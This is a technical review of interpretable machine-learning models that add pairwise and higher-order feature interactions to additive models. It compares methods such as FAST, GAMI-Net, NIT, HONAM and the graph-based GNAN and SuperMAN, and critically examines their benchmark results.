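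In that fitting stage, the single-feature curves stay fixed and small trees learn the pair functions from the residuals. Ordinary decision trees choose one cut at a time, but after step 1 no single cut on one feature reduces the error further, so their first cut would be arbitrary. Lou and colleagues instead search for three cuts together, one on the first feature and one on the second feature for each side of that cut. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) grew out of this work, and its software still offers FAST for ranking pairs. According to its documentation, InterpretML's *measure_interactions* uses up to 32 bins per feature by default, whereas Lou and colleagues used 8.

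The ranking matters less when the model can include most of the pairs. On Pole, a telecommunications dataset, the RMSE fell from 21.6 without pairs to 10.6 with pairs chosen by FAST and 11.4 with random pairs. Lou and colleagues allowed 1,000 pairs, and the dataset has fewer than 1,200, so a random choice included most of them. On Gisette, a digit-recognition task with about 5,000 features and over twelve million pairs, random pairs reduced the error rate only from 3.95% to 3.53%, while FAST reduced it to 2.91%. In both cases, 1,000 heatmaps are too many to read, so Lou and colleagues suggest ranking the finished terms by the standard deviation of their contributions and looking at the largest first.

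### Rules for which pairs may enter

*GAMI-Net* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020) builds a neural model on the same screening method. A separate sub-network produces each curve and each heatmap. The model adds three constraints meant to keep it small and its terms distinct.

To keep the model sparse, Yang and colleagues limit the number of terms. They measure a term's importance by the variance of its contribution over the training data. After training all the single-feature networks, they start from the constant alone, add the features one by one from most to least important, and measure the error on held-out data after each addition. The error usually falls, then rises as the extra features fit noise. They keep the smallest number of features that gives an error within a set tolerance of the minimum. If 12 features give the lowest error, 0.500, but 7 features already give 0.504, they keep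 7 at a tolerance of 1%. They later prune the pairs in a similar way.

GAMI-Net limits the pairs it considers by weak heredity, which allows a pair only if at least one of its features has been kept on its own. Strong heredity would require both. If five of 20 features are kept, weak heredity leaves 85 of the 190 pairs to examine, and strong heredity leaves 10. Yang and colleagues support this restriction by citing a meta-analysis of published factorial experiments, which found that real interactions tend to follow the heredity principle.

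The heredity rule excludes interactions between features that have no effect individually. If the outcome is the XOR of two features and all four combinations of their values are equally common, each feature's own curve is flat. Pruning removes both curves, so the pair is never ranked, even though it would explain the outcome completely. Without the heredity rule, FAST would find the pair immediately.

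Marginal clarity deals with overlap between curves and heatmaps. A model can move part of the age effect from the age curve into a heatmap that includes age, and its predictions stay the same. To discourage this, training adds a penalty for each curve and each heatmap that share a feature:

Ω = | average over all cases of fⱼ(xⱼ) × fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) |

If the heatmap contains a copy of the age curve, the two have the same sign everywhere, so the average of their products is large. If the heatmap contains only what is left after removing the age effect, the products cancel and Ω is zero. The penalty reduces the overlap but may not eliminate it.

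The single-feature networks are trained first, then the networks for the selected pairs are trained on the residuals, and finally all the surviving sub-networks are trained together. The single-feature curves can still adjust to the pairs in this last stage, whereas those of Lou and colleagues are fixed.

### Selection from inside the model

FAST and GAMI-Net both rank pairs with small trees that are not used again in a neural model. In *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2024) get their ranking from the trained neural model itself, which they call LA-NAM. Because many settings of the model's weights fit the data about equally well, they treat the weights as uncertain and describe the range with a Laplace approximation, a bell-shaped distribution centred on the trained weights. The same distribution provides uncertainty bands around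 each curve.

For the choice of pairs, Bouchiat and colleagues look at one number per feature, a multiplier on the output of its sub-network. If the multipliers of two features have a correlation of ρ in this distribution, their mutual information is

I = −½ log(1 − ρ²)

Mutual information measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. It is 0.005 for a correlation of 0.1 and 0.83 for a correlation of 0.9. The feature pairs with the highest values each get a joint sub-network, and the model then trains a little longer.

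This measure is less directly tied to interactions than FAST. Even if two features don't interact, their multipliers can be strongly correlated because the features carry overlapping information, so their contributions can't be separated using the data. Bouchiat and colleagues say only that high mutual information "can be an indication" that a joint network would help.

Adding ten pairs of features helped on much of their benchmark of 14 small and medium-sized datasets. They measured the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the true outcomes. It fell on all nine datasets with numerical outcomes. The drop was only 0.01 for car fuel consumption and for wine quality, but for the resistance of yacht hulls the measure fell from 1.81 to 0.76. LightGBM, an ensemble of trees that can combine features freely, scored 1.37 on the yacht data, though it stayed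 ahead on most of the other numerical datasets. On the five datasets with yes/no outcomes, no change was larger than 0.02, which is within the margin of error. All five have fewer than 700 cases, so real interactions may have been hard to find there, although the large gain on the yacht data came with only 308 cases.

Kishimoto and colleagues select the pairs during training. In their models, NAM-FS and NBM-FS, the user sets the number of curves, K₁, and the number of heatmaps, K₂, but not their features. (NBM-FS builds its curves and heatmaps from shared basis functions, like the neural basis model of Radenovic and colleagues.) Each input of each sub-network starts as a weighted average of all the features, for example 0.4 × age + 0.3 × heart rate + 0.3 × urea. A function called entmax makes the weights add up to 1 and can set some to exactly zero. Over the first 4,000 training steps, a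 setting called the temperature falls from 1 to 0.01, which pushes the largest weight towards 1 and the rest towards 0. After that, each input is a single feature, and the sub-networks continue training as usual.

The gradual change makes backpropagation possible. Backpropagation measures the effect of small changes, such as moving a weight from 0.4 to 0.41, which a hard choice between age and urea doesn't allow. Kishimoto and colleagues adapted the falling temperature from NODE-GAM, an earlier additive model that uses it to select features for "oblivious" decision trees. These trees apply the same test at every branch of a given level, and soft versions of the tests allow training by backpropagation. NODE-GAM can work with single features only or with pairs.

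With 500 features, 500 curves and 500 heatmaps, NAM-FS has 7.5 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the 849.8 million for all pairs. Kishimoto and colleagues tested it on six classification datasets with between 561 and 5,000 features:

- On guillermo, a dataset with 4,296 features, an ordinary neural additive model with a curve for every feature reached 77.1% accuracy. NAM-FS reached 79.1% with 50 curves and 50 heatmaps, and 80.1% with 500 of each. XGBoost reached 82.0%.
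- On small images of clothing, adding 500 heatmaps to 500 curves raised the accuracy from 86.0% to 89.5%, against 91.0% for an unrestricted network.
- On Epsilon and Gisette, plain logistic regression was more accurate than every other model in the comparison, so neither curves nor pairs were of use.

The guillermo result is the most encouraging for anyone who wants to interpret the model, because a model with a hundred plots predicted better than one with four thousand. Kishimoto and colleagues add that their method's advantages fade below 100 features.

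### One hill per pair

A model with few heatmaps can still be hard to check if each heatmap is complicated. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the heatmaps of models such as the EBM and NODE-GAM have irregular contours and sharp local fluctuations. An engineer can look at such a plot but cannot say whether it agrees with what is known about the machine. Koike's bivariate additive models (BAMs) give up most of that flexibility. Each pair contributes a single hill:

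f(x₁, x₂) = a × exp(−½(u₁² + u₂²))

Here u₁ and u₂ are the distances from the centre of the hill along its two axes, in units of its width. The contribution is a at the centre, 61% of a at a distance of one width, 14% at two widths and 1% at three. If a is negative, the hill becomes a valley. The hill can be rotated, and its width can differ on the two sides of the centre along each axis. It has eight parameters (the height, two coordinates for the centre, the angle and four widths), compared with thousands for a pair's sub-network in the earlier designs.

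A BAM's score is a constant plus the hills, with no separate curves. It selects the two features of each hill by gradually sharpening weights, as NAM-FS does. If both inputs settle on the same feature, the hill becomes a curve. The result depends a good deal on the random starting values, so Koike trains each model ten times and keeps the one with the lowest training error.

Koike's example predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic with three terms: a hill for women in first class, a valley for older passengers in third class, and a small hill for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, these terms contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097, and the constant is −0.010. The score is therefore about −1.92, which gives a survival probability of 0.13. Nearly all of the score comes from the valley for age and class, which matches what historians know about the evacuation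 and which a reader can check quickly.

One hill cannot represent XOR, which has two separate high corners, so a BAM needs two hills on the same pair. A reader then has to add up overlapping hills, which is harder than looking at them one at a time. The hills are also not centred on the data, so a contribution of zero means that the case lies far from the hill, not that it is average. Koike compares the plots with those of the EBM and SHAP, but does not test whether experts find more mistakes with hills than with free-form heatmaps.

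### How uneven the gain is

Koike also compared BAMs with other models on six datasets, using 15 hills. The comparison includes the EBM and NODE-GAM both with and without pairs, to show the effect of pairs. The first three datasets have numerical outcomes, and the other three have yes/no outcomes.

| Model | California Housing, RMSE | Bike Sharing, RMSE | Wine, RMSE | Titanic, AUC | Adult, AUC | Diabetes, AUC |
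|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.728 | 141.9 | 0.755 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.825 |
| EBM, no pairs | 0.550 | 99.8 | 0.698 | 0.857 | 0.928 | 0.829 |
| EBM, pairs | 0.462 | 49.4 | 0.667 | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.831 |
| NODE-GAM, no pairs | 0.597 | 100.2 | 0.704 | 0.846 | 0.918 | 0.829 |
| NODE-GAM, pairs | 0.538 | 57.6 | 0.685 | 0.844 | 0.919 | 0.832 |
| BAM, 15 hills | 0.589 | 66.0 | 0.721 | 0.869 | 0.912 | 0.824 |
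| XGBoost | 0.469 | 40.6 | 0.633 | 0.838 | 0.928 | 0.823 |

On Bike Sharing, adding pairs halved the EBM's error and closed about 85% of the gap to XGBoost. Koike attributes this to strong interactions in the data. A plausible interaction is between the hour and the type of day, since commuters create morning and evening peaks on working days but not at weekends. A model without pairs has to use the same daily curve for both. On California Housing, pairs reduced the EBM's error by 16%, enough to match XGBoost. On the wine data, they reduced it by about 4%.

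The EBM gained 0.001 on the Adult income dataset and 0.002 on Diabetes. Even the curves added little on Diabetes, where logistic regression scored only 0.007 below the best additive model. The Titanic scores vary by about 0.04 between test splits, which is too much to rank the models.

The BAM did well where interactions were strong. On Bike Sharing, its 15 hills achieved two thirds of the EBM's gain from pairs. The EBM's default setting allows five pairs per feature, or up to 65 heatmaps on top of the 13 curves for this dataset's 13 features. Elsewhere, the simplicity of the BAM's hills made it less accurate. On California Housing, Wine, Adult and Diabetes, it did worse than the EBM without any pairs, so Koike's phrase "comparable to standard GAMs" slightly overstates its accuracy. Koike ran most of the competing models at their default settings, so tuning could change some of these gaps.

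Lou and colleagues had found the same unevenness on their ten datasets. Pairs reduced the error rate from 17.8% to 8.6% in recognising letters, but only from 28.8% to 28.2% on a particle-physics task. On average, adding pairs from FAST reduced the additive model's error by 16% for numerical outcomes and 19% for yes/no outcomes. Random forests, which average many unrestricted trees, had 17% and 21% less error than the additive model, so pairs gave nearly all of the average improvement that unrestricted interactions did. Lou and colleagues think this may be because a limited dataset seldom contains enough cases to estimate more complicated functions well.

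In Koike's results and those of Bouchiat and colleagues, pairs helped more with numerical outcomes than with yes/no outcomes. This may be partly because ranking and classifying are easier than predicting exact values. For instance, an additive model can classify the AND of two features correctly but can't reproduce the function itself. The letter-recognition result shows that this pattern is only a tendency.

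### Comparisons over many datasets

A handful of datasets is too few to establish whether interpretable models are generally less accurate. Larger comparisons by several groups are evidence against a fixed loss of accuracy, but they do not show that the loss is always small.

Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022), in *GAM(e) changer or not?*, compared five additive models, including the EBM, the neural additive model and GAMI-Net, with six common alternatives, from linear regression to XGBoost. They used seven classification datasets and five with numerical outcomes, of 205 to 103,904 cases each, and ran all models with default or recommended settings. The EBM was the best interpretable model on all five numerical tasks and the best of all models on two of them. The largest gap between the best black box and the best additive model was 0.012 in F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision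 and recall) for classification and 0.019 in RMSE for numerical outcomes. Zschech and colleagues concluded that there is no strict trade-off between interpretability and accuracy on tabular data.

The difference of 0.019 is large relative to the errors themselves. On that bike-rental dataset, the EBM had an error of 0.060 and XGBoost 0.041, so the EBM's error was 46% higher. In Koike's table, the EBM's error on bike rentals is 22% higher than XGBoost's, even with pairs. Someone planning how many bicycles to supply would notice either difference. Zschech and colleagues' conclusion holds in that additive models often match black boxes and sometimes beat them, but bike rentals are a clear exception.

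Default settings also affected the plots. On the Adult data, the neural additive model overfitted and produced extremely jagged curves. Zschech and colleagues could not make these readable without intensive tuning and left them out of their main comparison of plots. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, instead searched for good settings for each model, which took 68,500 training runs. It compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and again found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data.

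The claim of *no strict trade-off* is modest, since a single dataset on which an additive model matches the best black box is enough to establish it. For someone choosing a model, it would be more useful to know how often the additive model matches the black box and how much accuracy it loses when it doesn't. Judging by the datasets where feature pairs matter most, the answer seems to vary widely.

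Another way to compare models is to score their accuracy and interpretability and find the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on both. *Exploring the balance between interpretability and performance* takes this approach with a constrainable neural additive model, or CNAM. Training starts from the solution of a fast tree-based additive model, such as an EBM, and continues with penalties the user chooses to trade accuracy for simpler terms or the reverse. In tests on 56 datasets against 12 other models, the CNAM was on the Pareto front on average. This result favors the CNAM, but it does not show that a model can be made more interpretable without losing accuracy. When the front contains several models, the more accurate ones are harder to interpret. Each model's position also depends on how interpretability is defined.

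The largest recent benchmark covers only interpretable methods, with no black boxes. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) evaluated nine methods on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and seven on 79 datasets with yes/no outcomes. They tuned every method separately for each dataset, with a limit on computing time. The methods ranked in a clear order for numerical outcomes. The EBM came first, ahead of a group that included IGANN, an additive model built from neural networks, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Linear models, single decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods came last. In raw scores, however, the EBM's lead over symbolic regression was not statistically significant.

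For yes/no outcomes, the EBM did slightly better than the other methods and naive Bayes, a simple method, did worse, but the rest could not be distinguished. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which method would do best from the properties of a dataset, such as its size and the overlap between its classes. This worked for numerical outcomes but not for yes/no outcomes. The benchmark included no black boxes, so it cannot measure how much accuracy is lost by using interpretable models. It does show that, among interpretable models, extra flexibility improves accuracy more reliably for numerical outcomes, which is consistent with the results for pairs.

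Billa and colleagues also explain that an earlier study by IGANN's developers found it more accurate than the EBM because the study allowed the EBM no pairs. Allowing pairs can therefore change which additive model ranks as most accurate, so this setting is worth checking first when reading such rankings.

Using neural networks for the curves does not by itself bring a comparable gain. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) compares tuned models on four datasets with numerical outcomes and four with yes/no outcomes. Neural additive models were only marginally better than classical additive models, and worse on some datasets. Hi-NAM, a variant with an added network that takes all the features as input, performed strongly, especially for numerical outcomes. That network can represent interactions of any order, but a heatmap cannot show what it has learned.

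## Sub-networks for larger groups of features

Curves and heatmaps cannot express every interaction. Suppose a fast heart rate is dangerous mainly when blood pressure is low and creatinine is high. The joint effect of any two of these features then depends on the third. A sub-network that takes in all three features can reproduce this interaction exactly, which no sum of single-feature and pairwise terms can do.

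### Several inputs, one contribution

In the invented intensive-care example, the constant was −2.0 and age contributed +0.8. Suppose a new model keeps these values but puts heart rate, blood pressure and creatinine into one group. The group's sub-network combines the three values in its hidden layers and outputs a single number, say +0.9. The score is then −2.0 + 0.8 + 0.9 = −0.3, which gives a probability of 0.43.

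The sum stays exact because the sub-network combines its features into a single number, which the model adds unchanged to the other contributions. Age still adds 0.8 for every patient of that age, whatever their heart rate. But the +0.9 is the joint contribution of heart rate, blood pressure and creatinine, and changing one of them shifts it by an amount that depends on the other two.

In the three-layer design of the original neural additive model, replacing three single-feature networks with one shared network reduces the number of weights from 19,203 to 6,529. But the shared function is harder to display, because a reader who wants to see all of it needs a separate heatmap of two features for every value of the third. Estimating the function also takes more data.

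### How quickly the data thin out

Cut the range of each feature into ten intervals. One feature then has ten cells, a pair has 100, and a group of g features has 10^g. The Crohn's disease dataset discussed below has 17,134 people, about 13,700 of them in the training set. If they were spread evenly, each cell would contain the following number of people:

| Features in the group | Cells, ten intervals each | People per cell | Cells, three intervals each | People per cell |
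|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,371 | 3 | 4,569 |
| 2 | 100 | 137 | 9 | 1,523 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 14 | 27 | 508 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1.4 | 81 | 169 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.014 | 729 | 19 |

With six features, even a crude division into low, medium and high leaves only 19 people per cell.

This arithmetic is too pessimistic in one respect, because real data are not spread evenly and many cells are impossible. For example, the total count of white blood cells is roughly the sum of the counts of its five main types, so most combinations of those six numbers never occur. A neural network also does not need data in every cell, because it estimates the empty ones by interpolating smoothly, but there are no data to check those estimates against. Shading on a single-feature curve can show the reader where cases are scarce, but no such plot exists for six features at once.

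### A limit on how many features may mix

An ordinary neural network mixes features freely, even when the data give it no reason to. Tsang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)*, trained networks with four hidden layers on 10,000 cases of the function

y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

This function has two separate pairwise interactions. With common forms of regularisation, the first hidden layer mostly kept the two pairs separate. In the second hidden layer, almost every unit that modelled either interaction depended on all four features. The network predicted well, but it could not be divided into one part for x₁ and x₂ and another for x₃ and x₄.

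NIT prevents this mixing by dividing the network into blocks, 20 of them in the experiments. All the features can enter every block at first, but after the first layer no connection runs from one block to another. Each block ends in one contribution to the sum, so a block is a sub-network whose feature group training has yet to decide. A gate for each combination of feature and block takes a value close to 0 or 1, and the order of a block is the number of its open gates. The user sets a maximum order K, and training adds this penalty to the error:

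max(largest order − K, 0) + λ × (average order of the blocks in use)

If K is 3 and three blocks have 5, 2 and 1 open gates, the first part is 2 and the average in the second part is about 2.7. The first part becomes zero once no block has more than K open gates. The second part still favours small groups, and λ sets its strength.

Training first adjusts the gates and weights together until the largest order settles at K or below. It then fixes the gates and retrains the weights from new random values. One training run therefore produces both the groups and their functions, and the groups may overlap. On the test function, NIT separated the two pairs completely and predicted about as well as the ordinary network.

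On real data, Tsang and colleagues raised K step by step until NIT did about as well as a random forest or an unrestricted network. Errors in the table are in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Model | Bike Sharing, RMSE | California Housing, RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model, no interactions | 0.55 | 0.506 |
| NIT, K = 2 | 0.31 | 0.448 |
| NIT, K = 3 | 0.26 | 0.437 |
| NIT, K = 4 | 0.240 | 0.43 |
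| Unrestricted neural network | 0.22 | 0.445 |

On Bike Sharing, going from pairs to groups of up to four closed most of the remaining gap to the unrestricted network. On California Housing, pairs had already closed it, and the further improvements from larger groups were about as large as the variation between test splits. For predicting readmission to intensive care within 30 days, the AUC was 0.76 with pairs and 0.77 with groups of up to six.

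The fourth dataset consists of small photographs of cats and deer, with 3,072 colour values as features. With K = 20, NIT matched the unrestricted network's AUC of 0.860. It had 20 blocks of at most 20 features each, so it used at most 400 of the colour values. Although the model is additive and sparse, nobody could interpret a function of 20 colour values. Limiting the order therefore makes a model easier to interpret only if the limit is low.

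NIT is not guaranteed to find the right groups. Tsang and colleagues point out that training can reach different solutions, that several blocks may learn the same interaction, and that testing one value of K after another is slow.

### Multiplying what single-feature networks produce

*Higher-order Neural Additive Models* takes the opposite approach and includes every group up to a chosen size. Giving each group its own network would be far too expensive, so Kim, Choi and Kim (2022), in *Higher-order Neural Additive Models*, build all the terms from single-feature networks. Each feature's network puts out a list of numbers instead of one. Write r₁ for the list that belongs to feature 1, r₂ for feature 2, and so on. The model, which they call HONAM, obtains the term for a pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and taking a weighted sum of the products:

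contribution of features 1 and 2 = w₁(r₁₁ × r₂₁) + w₂(r₁₂ × r₂₂) + …

For a group of three features, the model multiplies three lists. Each single feature also has its own term, a weighted sum of its list. The model can easily represent XOR using lists of length one that repeat the features. A weight of 1 on each single feature and −2 on the pair gives x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂.

The products need not be computed one by one, because the weights are the same for all groups of a given size. The model only needs the sum of all the products, and for pairs a shortcut gives it:

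sum over pairs = ½ [(sum of the values)² − (sum of the squared values)]

For the values 2, 3 and 4 this is ½(81 − 29) = 26, which equals 6 + 8 + 12. Kim and colleagues prove a similar formula for any order, so computing time grows in proportion to the number of features. The time needed to read the explanation grows faster, because the model can report a contribution for every pair and every group of three. The FICO credit data have 23 features, which form 253 pairs and 1,771 groups of three, and each feature appears in hundreds of them.

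HONAM's results also show that groups of three are rarely worthwhile. Kim and colleagues compared pairs, groups of three and groups of four on ten datasets, each with five random seeds. For numerical outcomes they report R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the model accounts for. On bike rentals, R² was 0.694 for an ordinary neural additive model, 0.925 with pairs and 0.952 with groups of three, slightly above XGBoost's 0.948. Groups of four added nothing further. On California Housing, R² fell from 0.810 with pairs to 0.804 with groups of three. None of the five classification datasets gained more than 0.002 in AUROC from groups of three or four. On both measures of accuracy, four of the five showed no gain with groups of three and scored slightly lower with groups of four than with pairs.

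Kim and colleagues suspect that including every combination adds noisy terms, and they suggest learning which ones to keep. Bike rentals provide the clearest evidence for larger groups in both HONAM and NIT, but both studies used the same public dataset, so this is only one example. A plausible reason for the benefit is that the daily pattern of rentals depends on both the type of day and the weather.

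### One function per feature on a graph

The most developed models with larger groups deal with graphs. A graph is a set of nodes, some connected by edges. In a molecule, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. Each node has features, such as the type of atom, and graphs can differ in size, so a model cannot simply give every feature of every node its own curve.

Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, solved this by sharing the curves between nodes. Their model, GNAN, has one function fₖ for each feature k and one distance function ρ, all of them small neural networks with a single input. For feature k at node i, it computes

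hᵢₖ = Σⱼ ρ(1/(1 + dᵢⱼ)) × fₖ(xⱼₖ) / nᵢⱼ

The sum runs over all nodes j, including i. Here dᵢⱼ is the number of edges on the shortest path between i and j, and nᵢⱼ is the number of nodes at that distance from i. Dividing by nᵢⱼ makes ρ the total weight of all nodes at a given distance, so ten distant atoms do not outweigh one close atom just because there are more of them. GNAN scores a node by summing its hᵢₖ over the features, and scores the whole graph by summing over the nodes as well.

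Take an invented molecule of three atoms in a chain, A–B–C, with one feature. Let the feature function give 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B and −0.1 for C, and let ρ be 1 for the atom itself, 0.4 at one bond and 0.1 at two bonds. Then

- h for A = 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.57
- h for B = 0.2 + 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.28
- h for C = −0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03

There are two ways to divide the score of 0.88 among the atoms. The first uses the three values of h, which measure what arrives at each atom. The second adds up everything that originates from each atom, which gives 0.65 for A, 0.36 for B and −0.13 for C, again totalling 0.88. C's value is small and positive in the first but negative in the second, because the first includes its neighbours' influence. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues warn that h mediates the influence of other nodes, and they derive the second method to measure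 the effect of a node's own features.

A few plots show the entire GNAN model. For a dataset of molecules that may cause mutations, they are one curve that falls with distance and one bar for each of 14 atom types. When Bechler-Speicher and colleagues drew two molecules with each atom sized by its importance, a carbon ring stood out in one and an NO₂ group in the other, both known causes of mutations. But GNAN adds up the contributions of individual atoms, so the importance of an NO₂ group is just the sum of its atoms' separate contributions. A nitrogen atom's contribution depends on its position in the molecule, but not on whether its neighbours are oxygen or carbon.

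Despite this restriction, GNAN was the best or second-best model on 9 of 13 tasks in a comparison with six other graph networks. Its largest shortfall in accuracy was 3.6 percentage points, on a dataset of compounds tested against tumour growth.

### Two levels of grouping

Two publications removed GNAN's restriction to single features. *Graph Mixing Additive Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and colleagues, 2025), a short abstract about work in progress, presented a model called GMAN, and *SUPERMAN* describes the same design at greater length. Both apply it mainly to medical tests taken at irregular times. Each type of test, such as haemoglobin, forms its own graph, a chain with one node for each measurement, and the distance between two nodes is the time between the measurements. The model can therefore use the dates as they are, without filling in values for days without a test.

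The first step changes the functions within a graph. ExtGNAN, an extension of GNAN, divides the features of a node into disjoint groups and gives each group F one network ψ with several inputs:

h(j, F) = Σ_w ρ(t_w − t_j) × ψ_F(features of w in F)

The sum runs over all measurements w in the graph, each taken at time t_w. For a group of one feature, the function reduces to GNAN's single-feature function, except that ExtGNAN omits the division by nᵢⱼ. The network ψ_F outputs as many numbers as F has features, but the model later adds them up, so the group makes a single contribution.

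The second step groups whole graphs. A modeller can put CRP and faecal calprotectin, two markers of inflammation, into one signal group so that the model can learn how they interact over time. SuperMAN applies the same ExtGNAN to each graph in the group, which turns each test's history into a list of numbers h. A DeepSets module, a standard design for inputs in no particular order, then combines the lists:

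group output = g(f(h₁) + f(h₂) + … + f(h_m))

Both f and g are neural networks. The network f processes each test's list separately, and g processes the sum, which is where the tests mix. The model skips this module for a test in a group of its own. Each signal group has its own ExtGNAN, and the model adds up the outputs of all the groups.

The grouping decides which contributions a reader can still obtain:

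| Contribution of | Available if |
|---|---|
| one feature of one measurement | the feature is alone in its feature group and the test is alone in its signal group |
| one measurement | the test is alone in its signal group |
| one test, over all its measurements | the test is alone in its signal group |
| one signal group | always |

When a model groups only one pair of tests, it hides the separate contributions of those two tests but still shows the contribution of each individual measurement from all the others.

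Even for a test that stands alone, the contribution of a measurement includes influence from every other measurement in the chain. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues define the contribution as the sum of h at that measurement's node, which corresponds to the first of the two accounts in the molecule example. A large node in their plots of individual patients therefore marks a time at which a lot of influence accumulates, but the value measured at that time may have supplied little of it. The contributions still add up to the score, but a reader would need the second account, as in GNAN, to learn what a particular measurement supplied.

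### What the two theorems establish

Both accounts of the design contain the same two theorems. The first is that SuperMAN is strictly more expressive than GNAN, meaning that it can represent every function GNAN can and some that GNAN cannot. The proof uses a graph with one node and two yes/no features. On this graph, GNAN reduces to f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), which cannot compute XOR, while SuperMAN can compute it by putting both features in one group.

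The second theorem is the same result for signal groups. For example, suppose two graphs have one yes/no value each. If each graph is in its own group, the model is again a sum and cannot compute XOR. If they share a group, the model can compute XOR when f leaves its input unchanged and g(s) = s(2 − s). The sum s is 0, 1 or 2, and g maps these to 0, 1 and 0.

For grouping to make the model "strictly more expressive", a grouped model must also be able to represent every function an ungrouped one can. The proof of the second theorem omits this requirement, which doesn't always hold. Two tests in separate groups have separate networks, so together they can contribute x₁ − x₂. Within a group, they share one network and the model adds the results, so it gives (1,0) and (0,1) the same output and cannot subtract one test from the other. This limitation disappears if the features of each measurement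 also identify the test, because the shared network can then process each test differently. The training settings for GMAN include learned codes for the biomarker, which would serve this purpose.

The theorems do not bound how many training cases a model needs to learn the extra functions. HONAM's order-3 models can also represent more functions than its order-2 models, but they predicted no better on most datasets.

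### The experiments

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tested SuperMAN on two medical tasks and one about fake news, training each model with three random seeds. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the ± figures are standard deviations over the seeds.

| Task | Cases | Measure | Best competing model | SuperMAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset of Crohn's disease | 17,134 people | AUPRC | 83.36 ± 0.40 (GRU-D) | 83.93 ± 0.27 |
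| Intensive-care stay over 72 hours | 11,988 patients | AUPRC | 97.00 ± 0.40 (DGM²) | 97.41 ± 0.38 |
| Fake news | 5,464 articles | accuracy | 96.77 ± 0.1 (GraphConv) | 97.34 ± 0.2 |

The competitors are black boxes, so merely matching their performance would count in favour of an additive model. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues describe the results as state of the art, but the margins are too small to confirm this.

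The data on Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, come from Danish health registries and cover 8,567 people who later received the diagnosis and 8,567 controls of similar age, so chance level is 50. The model's input is each person's history of 17 routine tests from before the diagnosis. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained on 80% of the people, chose settings on 10% and tested on the remaining 10%. The strongest competitor, GRU-D, is a network that processes measurements in order and accounts for the gaps between them. SuperMAN's lead of 0.57 is about twice the standard error of the difference, but with only three runs of each model, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

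Bechler-Speicher and colleagues could also tune how SuperMAN grouped the tests, an option its competitors lacked. They tried six groupings for each medical task, including no grouping, and describe the grouping as a "manually tuned hyperparameter". The most accurate grouping for Crohn's disease has seven groups. Platelets, haemoglobin and iron are each in a group alone, so only these three of the 17 tests keep contributions of their own. The other 14 share groups of two, three or six.

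In the intensive-care task, the model uses 36 signals from a patient's first 48 hours to predict whether the stay will exceed 72 hours. About 93% of stays do, so chance-level AUPRC is already about 93, and a high score reveals little about how good a model is. *Graph-Guided Network for Irregularly Sampled Multivariate Time Series* (2021) introduced a competing model, Raindrop, and the data splits that SuperMAN uses. It reports AUPRCs between 95.7 and 97.0 for nine models, but their AUROCs are only between 65.1 and 72.5, where chance level is 50. It also reports an AUPRC of 97.0 for Raindrop, whereas the SuperMAN comparison lists 96.32. This difference is larger than SuperMAN's lead of 0.41.

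It is also unclear how much of the intensive-care model a reader could inspect, because the appendix to *SUPERMAN* gives two different groupings. It first describes one group of respiratory signals and 29 signals on their own, so most signals would keep their own contributions. It then lists nine groups that cover all 36 signals, which would leave no signal with its own contribution.

The earlier abstract reports a wider margin on the same patients. GMAN, with seven respiratory signals in one group and the other 29 handled separately, reached an AUROC of 76.64 ± 1.2, compared with 72.5 ± 2.4 for the best competitor. This is the better evidence that the design can predict well, because AUROC is more informative here than AUPRC, but it also comes from three seeds. The abstract describes the task as predicting deaths in hospital. This is probably a mistake, since the competitors' scores are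 identical to those in *Graph-Guided Network for Irregularly Sampled Multivariate Time Series*, where the label is the length of stay.

For fake news, each graph represents one article and the users who shared it. The graphs come from *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection* (2021), and half of the 5,464 articles are fake. SuperMAN splits each sharing tree into the paths along which the article travelled. Single-node paths form one signal group, which the model can combine freely. All the other paths share one ExtGNAN, but each keeps its own contribution. The test set is 10% of the data, or about 546 articles, so the lead of 0.57 percentage points is about three articles.

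This task also includes features that can be grouped without losing any useful explanation. The features of a user include 768 numbers that a language model produced from the user's earlier posts. No one could interpret a curve for just one of these numbers, but a reader might understand the contribution of the posts as a whole.

### Noise and calibration

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also used the Crohn's disease data to test robustness. They trained three models on clean data and then added random errors to the test values. With errors of a fixed size (a standard deviation of 0.5), AUPRC fell by 0.4% for SuperMAN, 10.8% for a model called mTAND and 40.6% for Raindrop. With errors proportional to the values, and the same setting of 0.5, it fell by 0.4%, 7.8% and 1.3%. SuperMAN was much more robust than mTAND in both tests, but its advantage over Raindrop nearly disappeared in the second.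 The comparison did not include GRU-D, the closest competitor in accuracy.

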